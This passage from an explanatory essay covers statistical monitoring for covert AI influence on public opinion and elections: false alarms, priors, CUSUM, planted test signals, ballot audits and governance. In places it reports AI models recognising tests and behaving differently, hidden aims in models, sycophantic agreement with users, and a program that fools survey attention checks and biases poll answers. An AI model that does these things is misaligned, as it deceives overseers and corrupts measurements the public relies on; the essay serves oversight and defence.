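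*Why, When and How to Adjust Your P Values?*, which is about genetics, favors this approach because it misses fewer real effects. That is sensible for deciding which leads to investigate. For a public accusation, the Bonferroni correction seems safer, because even one false alarm in 20 would mean wrongly accusing someone.

Real indicators are correlated, because a war or a recession moves many of them at once. If any two of the 1,000 have a correlation of 0.25, the average is still 50 false alarms per round. But a common shock of two standard deviations in the suspicious direction raises the number to about 230, and a shock of the same size in the other direction lowers it to about one. A common shock may therefore set off many alarms at once and be mistaken for a coordinated campaign.

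### Choosing the test after seeing the data

These corrections fail if nobody knows how many tests were run. Suppose an analyst notices that opinion on one topic moved oddly in one region, among users of one chatbot, during one month. With 10 regions, 5 topics, 4 chatbots and 5 months to choose from, the analyst could have noticed any of 1,000 such patterns. The most extreme of them will typically have a p-value of about 0.001 by chance alone. The analyst may report only that one and may believe it was the only test.

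Investigations of nurses suspected of murder have gone wrong in this way. They often start with a surprising number of deaths among one person's patients (Royal Statistical Society, *RSS publishes report on dealing with uncertainty in medical “murder” cases*). If each nurse has a one in 10,000 chance of having such a cluster of deaths, about 10 out of 100,000 nurses will have one. The statistician Richard Gill told Leiden University (2023) that investigators who see such a cluster may assume there is a murderer and then concentrate on evidence that fits.

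The best way to check an alarm is to run the test on new data, as Simonsohn did with two more of Smeesters's papers. A one-off event such as an election provides no second set of data for checking a test devised afterwards. The alternative is to choose the tests before the event.

### Where could a prior come from?

To use Bayes' rule, examiners need a prior, the probability they gave to covert influence before seeing the alarm. The prior has to match the question they are asking, because the chance that a given answer is manipulative differs from the chance that a given model has a hidden aim or that somebody used AI to sway a given election.

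For single answers, the best prior may come from large samples of real conversations. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used AI to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. It found a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality in 0.076% of them, about one in 1,300. With that prior, only about 0.3% of GPT-4.1's flags would be right.

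But this figure is a poor measure of covert influence. In most of the worrying cases, Claude was agreeing too readily with what users already believed, and a skilful manipulator wouldn't leave such obvious signs. Errors could also account for much of the figure because it is so low. If the classifier wrongly labelled just 0.05% of conversations as severe, about two-thirds of the severe cases would be false. Rates also varied by topic, with moderate or severe potential for this and two related harms appearing in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software.

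There are proofs of concept for hidden aims in whole models, but no confirmed case in a major chatbot. The prior probability that a given model has a hidden aim can therefore be set low, but not extremely low. If auditors had examined 50 models with a perfect test and found nothing, the true share with a hidden aim could still be almost 6%, at the 95% confidence level. Real audits are far from perfect, so they rule out even less.

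If examiners know a judge's power, meaning the share of problems it catches, even a flag rate near zero helps them estimate how common the problems are. For example, if a judge reliably catches one problem in five and flags none of 10,000 answers, the prevalence is probably below 0.15%. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI judges that check automated transaction agents, therefore goes a little too far when it argues that a near-zero flag rate gives no information about prevalence if the judge misses most problems. But for an unfamiliar kind of manipulation, the power could be zero. When Srivastav and colleagues named no category, o3 missed all of about 200 deliberately vague answers.

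So reasonable people can start from very different priors. This table shows what they should then believe after various results. The "good test" has 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate:

| Prior | One flag from GPT-4.1 | One alarm from a good test | Two independent alarms from good tests | No alarm from a good test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 1.6% | 20% | 0.02% |
| 1% | 4% | 14% | 72% | 0.2% |
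| 10% | 32% | 64% | 97% | 2% |
| 50% | 81% | 94% | 99.6% | 17% |

After one alarm, a sceptic and a believer will still disagree widely about whether covert AI influence occurred, but a second alarm will bring their estimates much closer. The second alarm counts in full only if it doesn't share the first one's weaknesses. A second analysis of the same election returns would share them.

Even an alarm with a tiny p-value can leave manipulation unlikely. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the baseline is wrong by enough to set off the alarm without any manipulation. The false-positive rate is then at least 5%, so the alarm can multiply the odds of manipulation by at most 20, even if its p-value is one in a million. Someone who initially thought manipulation was 0.1% likely should still think it is only about 2% likely. A second kind of evidence would do more to persuade that person than more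 data of the same kind.

### The costs of being wrong

How probable manipulation must be before anyone acts depends on what the action is. Let *F* be the cost of acting on a false alarm and *M* the cost of ignoring a real one. Acting is worthwhile if the probability is higher than

*F* / (*F* + *M*).

If missing a real hidden aim does 50 times as much harm as investigating a model's training records, an investigation is worthwhile whenever the probability of such an aim is above 2%. If wrongly annulling an election is three times as bad as letting a manipulated result stand, annulment is justified only when the probability of manipulation is at least 75%. The 14% in the table is therefore high enough to investigate but far too low to accuse anyone.

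False accusations can do terrible harm. In Bolivia in 2019, a faulty analysis helped to bring down a president. The Dutch nurse Lucia de Berk was arrested in 2001, sentenced to life in prison, and declared innocent by a court only in 2010 (Gill, Fenton and colleagues, 2021, *Statistical issues in Serial Killer Nurse cases*). In a murder case, it is usually clear that there was a murder. *Healthcare serial killer or coincidence?* (Green, Gill and colleagues, 2022) points out that in cases like hers, investigators are unsure both whether there was a crime and who was responsible. Claims of covert AI influence have the same two uncertainties.

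People can also misuse alarms deliberately. With 50 false alarms in every round, a losing candidate who wants to blame AI will always find one to cite. A government could cite a test for coordination to dismiss real protesters as bots. The test's errors may also affect some political groups more than others, as in the Telegram experiment. People who are flagged can hardly prove their innocence, because a passport can show that they exist but not that a chatbot had no part in forming their opinions.

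False alarms harm honest AI systems and their users too. The warning about ChatGPT's political lean made it less persuasive. A false warning about a chatbot would presumably have the same effect, leading people to discount accurate information.

Misses can be just as serious as false alarms. An unnoticed slant can continue for years and affect several elections, which can't be rerun. Because the worst cases are so bad, even improbable alarms are worth investigating, as long as the investigation takes few resources and the suspects stay anonymous. Misses are harder to learn from, though, because examiners will hear about false alarms from the people they accuse but may never find out what they missed.

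## How could monitoring be designed, and who could run it?

Examiners who choose their baselines and tests before an event can avoid many of the false alarms and some of the missed cases described so far. AI companies could provide the best evidence by releasing new models to randomly chosen users first and letting outsiders check the effects. No organisation seems to do this routinely to look for covert influence, and existing law gives outsiders only some of the data they would need.

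### Three places to look

Investigators can look inside AI companies, on the platforms where people post, or in outcomes such as votes, prices and polls.

AI companies have the most direct evidence of campaigns, because their records show what users asked for. The Burke Institute's operators used VPNs, which hide a user's location, to get around a block on access from Russia. OpenAI still identified their accounts and found their posts on five platforms. One operator was also writing for a German Telegram channel that criticised Ukraine and the EU. But each company's records cover only its own models, and they offer little protection if the company itself is the source of the slant.

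Auditors can cheaply check the model for a slant by asking it thousands of questions through ordinary accounts, but they may miss one that appears only for certain users. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that recent models often infer that a prompt may be a test, so audits may not show their ordinary behaviour.

Platforms know far more about their accounts than outside researchers do, including which devices people use. Schroeder and colleagues want platforms to run detectors continuously and open them to public audits. The detectors would look for suspicious coordination rather than false statements, so nobody would have to decide what is true. But quiet networks can evade such detectors, and platforms have a financial reason not to search thoroughly, because fake accounts inflate the engagement figures that bring in revenue. Platforms'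 records also don't cover private conversations with a chatbot.

Votes, prices and polls reflect influence from every source, including sources nobody has thought of, but they also reflect everything else that happens in a country.

| Where to look | What investigators can find | What they are likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies' usage records | Accounts and prompts behind a campaign | Models that run elsewhere, or a slant from inside the company |
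| Audits of model answers | Small average slants | Slants reserved for certain users, or different behaviour under test |
| Platform records | Accounts that act together | Private chats and patient, varied networks |
| Votes, prices and polls | Large effects from any source | Small effects, and the cause of any effect |

Because these weaknesses differ, a suspicious result from one method is a good reason to try another. For example, if opinion on a merger shifts in an unusual way among one chatbot's users, auditors can ask that chatbot about the merger 10,000 times.

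### Archives and randomised releases

An auditor who wants to know in 2028 whether a model's answers have changed will need answers from 2026. Companies retire old models, so someone has to save their dated answers to a fixed set of questions. The archive should also include the instructions that companies gave the models and, if possible, the models themselves. It should also include writing and survey answers that people are known to have produced without AI, which become harder to collect every year.

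The archive's keepers can publish a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters calculated from the whole file, to show that nobody has altered the archive since. Changing a single letter changes the hash, and constructing a different file with the same hash is practically impossible.

An archive can show that a model has changed, but not what its users would have thought if it hadn't. To estimate that, a company could give a randomly chosen group of users the new version a few months later than everyone else. Both groups would follow the same news, and they would differ in age or politics only by chance. Studies of accidental events, such as Italy's ChatGPT ban, lack this random assignment.

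The groups must be large, because detecting a difference of half a percentage point on a yes-or-no question, with 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate, takes about 124,000 survey answers from each group. With 1,000 answers from each, the smallest detectable difference is about 5.6 points. A company with hundreds of millions of users could collect 124,000 answers, but an outside pollster would struggle to.

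A company could also stagger a release by region. Suppose it randomly chooses ten of 20 regions to get the new version a month early, and opinion then shifts more in each of those ten than in any of the others. There are 184,756 ways to choose ten regions from 20, so if the new version had no effect, the chance of picking exactly the ten with the largest shifts would be 1 in 184,756. A recession could easily hit ten regions harder than the rest, but those are very unlikely to be the same ten the company chose. The test therefore doesn't need a model of how opinion normally moves, which was the source of error in many of the earlier cases.

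But randomisation doesn't solve the other problems of comparing users. A slant that the old and new versions share still cancels out in the comparison, and a real effect still doesn't prove a hidden aim.

### Rules fixed in advance

Before any data arrive, the examiners should write down which indicators they will test, how they will test them and what will count as an alarm. Tracking a few well-chosen indicators is better than tracking everything, because more tests require a stricter threshold to limit false alarms. Suppose the examiners check 50 indicators every month for ten years and will accept one false alarm. That is 6,000 tests, so each needs a p-value below 1 in 6,000 to raise an alarm. If a single test at the 5% level would detect an effect 80% of the time, a test at this stricter level would detect it only about 14% of the time. With five indicators, each test would detect it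 about a third of the time.

Publishing the rules in advance would help a manipulator avoid detection, but keeping them secret would let the examiners change them later. The examiners can mostly solve this problem by publishing only a hash of the rules beforehand and releasing the rules after the event, when anyone can check that the two match. Some outside critics should also read the rules in confidence before the event to catch errors. In Bolivia, other researchers found errors in the OAS's method and code only long after those errors had caused harm.

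### A running total for slow drift

A slant that grows slowly may never produce a week that stands out. The usual way to detect it is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954 for industrial inspection. It adds up small deviations and signals a change when the total passes a set threshold.

Suppose an auditor asks a chatbot 625 questions a week about a company, and without any slant 50% of the answers are favourable. Chance alone makes the weekly figure vary by about 2 points. The auditor wants to detect a rise to 52%, and proceeds as follows:

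1. Start the running total at zero.
2. Each week, take the percentage of favourable answers and subtract 51, which is halfway between the honest level and the level to detect.
3. Add the result to the running total. If the total falls below zero, reset it to zero.
4. Raise the alarm when the total exceeds 10.

Ten weeks with a real slant of about 2 points might look like this:

| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
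|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable answers (%) | 51 | 53 | 50 | 54 | 52 | 49 | 53 | 54 | 51 | 55 |
| Running total | 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 8 | 12 |

The alarm goes off in week 10. If there is no slant, a false alarm occurs about once every 930 weeks (18 years) on average. A test that looked at each week separately, with equally rare false alarms, would go off only in a week above 56%. It would take about a year on average to detect the same slant, compared with about ten weeks for the running total.

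The running total would take about 140 weeks to detect a half-point slant. The auditor can shorten this by asking more questions, which isn't possible when the data come from elections. With 10,000 answers a week, the figure would vary by chance by only half a point, and after adjusting the limits the auditor would detect a half-point slant in about ten weeks.

The method depends on the 50% baseline being accurate. If the honest level were 51%, a false alarm would come after about 38 weeks on average. Continually updating the baseline to avoid this, for example by using the average of the previous 12 weeks, could hide a gradual slant. If a manipulator added a tenth of a point every week, the slant would reach ten points in about two years, but each week's answers would still be only about 0.65 points above the moving baseline. Measured against an archived baseline, the same drift would set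 off the alarm within about six months.

### Secretly planted signals

A monitor that finds nothing is reassuring only if we know how likely it was to detect real influence. One good way to measure this is to plant fake signals, as physicists do when they search for gravitational waves, faint ripples in space from events such as collisions of black holes. In September 2010, a few members of the LIGO and Virgo collaborations secretly moved the detectors' mirrors to imitate a passing wave. Their colleagues noticed the signal, analysed it for about six months and prepared a paper announcing the discovery before they opened an envelope in March 2011 and learned that the signal was fake. In an earlier test, in 2007, they noticed a planted signal but judged it too weak to claim as a discovery.

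A monitor for covert influence could be tested with planted signals. An independent party might add a half-point shift to some of the survey files before the analysts see them, or give auditors a copy of a model trained to slightly favour one company. This changes only the test material, so no real voter is manipulated. If the analysts find 30 of 50 planted signals, their power to detect signals of that kind is about 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of 45% to 74%. If they find none of the 50, their power is probably below 6%, and their failure to find real influence is almost no evidence that it is absent.

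Planted signals also discourage hasty announcements, because analysts have to confirm with the keeper that an alarm isn't a test before they make it public. The delay could be awkward just after an election, but the check takes only a few minutes.

Like the fictional Telegram campaigns, planted signals measure power only against tactics that somebody has thought of. Schroeder and colleagues suggest running AI agents in a simulated social network to discover tactics that defenders haven't anticipated. That should help, but only if the simulation resembles a real platform more closely than the simulated Telegram did.

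### Checking the count instead of the cause

For vote counts, a risk-limiting audit is a much better method than looking for anomalies. It compares the reported result with a random sample of paper ballots. If the reported winner is wrong, the probability that the audit misses the error is at most the risk limit, which officials set beforehand (Fuller, Harrison and Russell, 2026, *Sublinear Risk-Limiting Audits from Direct Ballot Selection and Statistical Ballot Manifests*). This guarantee doesn't depend on the voting machines, or on whether a hacker, an AI system or a software fault caused the error.

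The most efficient kind is the comparison audit, in which people read randomly chosen ballots and check each one against the machine's record of it. *Introduction to Risk-Limiting Election Audits*, a set of course notes from the University of California, Berkeley, derives the number of ballots needed. For a margin of 2% of all ballots and a risk limit of 5%, the reasoning is roughly this:

1. If the reported winner didn't really win, the machine records must overstate the winner's lead by at least 2% of the number of ballots.
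2. One wrong record can overstate the lead by two votes at most, when a ballot for the loser appears as a vote for the winner. So at least 1% of the records must be wrong.
3. The chance that *n* random ballots all match their records is then at most 0.99ⁿ, which falls below 5% at 299 ballots.

In practice auditors use a slightly larger sample, because under this simple rule a single two-vote error would force them to count every ballot by hand. They add a safety factor γ, a little above 1. With a margin of μ and no discrepancies, they can stop when

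(1 − μ / 2γ)ⁿ ≤ 5%.

For γ = 1.1 this takes 329 ballots. If one sampled ballot overstates the lead by one vote, the number rises to 395, or to 591 if the overstatement is two votes. If errors keep turning up, the auditors continue until they have counted every ballot, and the hand count replaces the reported result.

The 329 ballots are enough for a town or for a country, because the number depends on the margin and not on the size of the electorate. Florida's 537-vote margin in 2000 would have required about 74,000 ballots, just over 1% of the total, if every one had matched a machine record. (Many of Florida's ballots had ambiguous marks, so a full hand count would have been more likely.)

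The audit does make some demands:

- There must be paper ballots that show what voters wanted, and a machine record for each one that auditors can match to the paper. Many machines shuffle the ballots to protect secrecy, which makes a particular ballot hard to find. When auditors have to recount whole batches instead, the work grows enormously. For a 1% margin in Connecticut, Fuller and colleagues give figures of about 1,200 ballots with individual matching and more than 500,000 with batches.
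- Auditors need an accurate list of how many ballots are in each batch. Errors in this list about as large as the margin can invalidate the guarantee. Making the list usually means handling every ballot, which in Fuller and colleagues' model takes 95 to 99% of the audit time in large states at moderate margins. They propose checking the machines' own figures against rough independent estimates, such as the weight of each stack, followed by hand counts of a random sample of batches.
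- Nobody may have added, removed or replaced ballots. If Russian officials stuff a box with paper ballots and the machine counts them correctly, every record will match. *Public Evidence from Secret Ballots* (2017) therefore recommends combining risk-limiting audits with compliance audits, which check things such as the lists of people who voted and the records of who had custody of the ballots.

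Comparing paper ballots with their records can't detect persuasion, because a misled voter's ballot matches its record like any other. An auditor would need to know how everyone would have voted without the chatbot. The closest substitute is a randomly chosen group kept from using it, but this gives only an average effect, with a margin of error, and somebody has to create the group before the election.

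### Survey answers that nobody gave

Monitoring persuasion therefore depends heavily on surveys, which AI can also corrupt. For *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built a program that takes online surveys by itself. For each survey, it adopts a random identity, including age, income, education and party, and remembers its earlier answers. It spends a realistic time reading each question, moves the mouse as a person would, and makes and corrects typing mistakes.

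The program passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of standard attention checks. On a question where humans were supposed to type 17 and language models the first five digits of pi, it typed 17 every time. It could also feign ignorance, naming 95.5% of US state capitals correctly when posing as someone with a postgraduate degree but only 30.0% when posing as someone who hadn't finished high school. Westwood also found that the program would bias its poll answers when instructed to.

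Fooling a monitor may be much easier than influencing the public, because a few programs posing as poll respondents could ruin the measurements it needs. If the public is evenly divided and 20 of a poll's 1,000 respondents are programs that all give the same answer, the result moves from 50% to 51%. Ten programs could hide a real half-point shift in opinion by giving the opposite answer.

It is less clear that this is happening. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that passing checks in one survey is much easier than staying on a commercial survey panel, which tracks its members' devices and behaviour over time. They also complain that Westwood hasn't released his code. Two of the five authors have ties to Prolific, a company that runs such a panel.

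Prolific also paid for the main study of how common AI respondents are. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, the study's detector flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but around 16% of 400 from Amazon's Mechanical Turk. The flagged answers were mostly poor, which suggests they came from scripted bots rather than AI chatbots, since the chatbots the researchers tested did better than people on nearly every measure.

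The detector had made no mistakes on 125 surveys completed by AI and 124 completed by people. But 124 correct results on people's surveys are compatible with a false-positive rate of up to 2.4%, so all the flags at the 12 companies could be false. The test is also weak evidence of how well the detector would catch a program designed to evade it. Westwood points out that outsiders can't check the detector because Prolific hasn't released it. The study is good evidence that the better panels didn't have large numbers of AI respondents, but much weaker evidence that AI made up less than 1% of respondents, and even 1% would matter to a monitor looking for a half-point shift.

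A monitor could protect itself by recruiting some respondents by post or in person, from a random list of addresses, and comparing their answers with those of the online panel. This is slow and expensive, but it would be much harder to get large numbers of programs onto such a list.

### Who could run a monitor?

Schroeder and colleagues propose an "AI Influence Observatory", a network of universities, charities and international institutions. Its members would agree on standards of evidence, give approved researchers a secure place to analyse sensitive data, and combine statistics with the work of journalists and whistleblowers. For serious incidents that cross borders, an impartial body would investigate and publish a verified report, which national regulators could act on. A network would be harder for one government to capture or shut down than a single agency, but it couldn't force anyone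 to hand over data. The proposal is also mainly about swarms of fake accounts, not slanted chatbots.

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act supplies some of the missing power to obtain data. It lets approved researchers request internal data from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to study risks to society, including to elections. A national regulator decides on each request, and the company can ask for changes if sharing the data would expose trade secrets or create a security problem. The EU adopted the law in October 2022, the month before ChatGPT came out. The law is well suited to studying coordinated accounts, but lawmakers didn't write it with private chatbot conversations in mind.

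The EU AI Act applies to the models themselves. It bans AI systems that use deliberately manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The accompanying code of practice lists harmful manipulation as one of those risks. The European Commission can evaluate these models itself, and a panel of independent scientists can alert it to problems. But the Act gives outside researchers no equivalent of Article 40, and neither law requires companies to hold out a random group of users.

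In the United States, cooperation on election security weakened before the November 2026 midterms. On election day in 2024, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) ran a war room to share intelligence with state and local officials, and briefed reporters every few hours. Political Wire's *CISA Retreats From Election Security Ahead of Midterms* (2026) quotes a New York Times report that the agency would be largely absent this time. ABC News' *40 days to midterms, election officials say new US cyber plan comes* (2026) reports that CISA released a security plan for election infrastructure 40 days before the vote, which election officials called too late.

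Even a very good detector would be of little use if its alarms didn't reach anyone who could act on them. According to a CNN report quoted in Political Wire's *Election Officials Brace for Foreign Threats* (2026), intelligence officials were still tracking Russian, Chinese and Iranian efforts to influence voters, but cuts had damaged their ability to warn election officials, and the channels for doing so were at their weakest since 2016. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier*, describes a similar decline in cooperation with industry.

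### Privacy, political misuse and company control

People tell chatbots about their health, marriages and politics, so a system that searches conversations for influence could easily be used for surveillance. But most of the tests described here don't need to identify anyone. Outside researchers could write the analysis, run it on the company's own computers and take away only the totals. The company could also add a small random number to each total to hide any one person's contribution. For a count among 100,000 users, adding or subtracting about 15 people changes the percentage by 0.015 points, while the sampling error is about 0.16 points. This protection therefore reduces accuracy very little, as long as researchers don't ask so many questions that they can work out the true totals.

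Following up an alarm is more intrusive, because investigators may have to read particular conversations. Requiring a court's permission to read them would be reasonable, as it is for other private records. Studies that link people's conversations to their later opinions should rely on volunteers, even though volunteers may differ from other users.

Political misuse is harder to prevent. Schroeder and colleagues note that domestic politicians are often among the most prolific sources of manipulation, and that governments could use badly designed rules to punish platforms selectively. A government could also exploit the alarms that monitoring raises. News From The States' *Dems in Congress say they’re wary Trump won't accept results of election* (2026) reports that leading Democrats on the congressional intelligence committees were preparing for President Trump to allege foreign interference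 to discredit unfavourable results.

Having the examiners fix their rules in advance offers some protection, because a politician can't then pick whichever of 1,000 indicators looks odd. Publishing every result, including the tests that found nothing, would also help, as would giving the power to annul an election to a court rather than to the people who run the monitor. Schroeder and colleagues want companies to disclose promptly when they have flagged an account for coordination, and to have a process for correcting mistakes. A determined politician could still make false claims, as politicians can without a monitor, but others could check those claims against a public record of the monitor's results and error rates.

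The last objection is that AI companies control the data and may have something to hide. A company could delete incriminating conversations before auditors arrive, or serve unslanted answers to accounts it recognises as theirs. Auditors can make this risky by using ordinary accounts that the company can't identify and asking volunteers to save their own conversations. If the company has to publish a hash of its records every day, auditors can detect any later changes to them.

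Volunteers' copies would also reveal deletions from the start, by the same arithmetic as a ballot audit. If the company had removed 1% of all conversations at random, the chance that its records still contained all of 299 saved ones would be just under 5%. This works only if the company can't tell which users are saving their conversations. It also wouldn't catch a company that deleted only a handful, but so few slanted conversations could hardly change an election unless it was extremely close.
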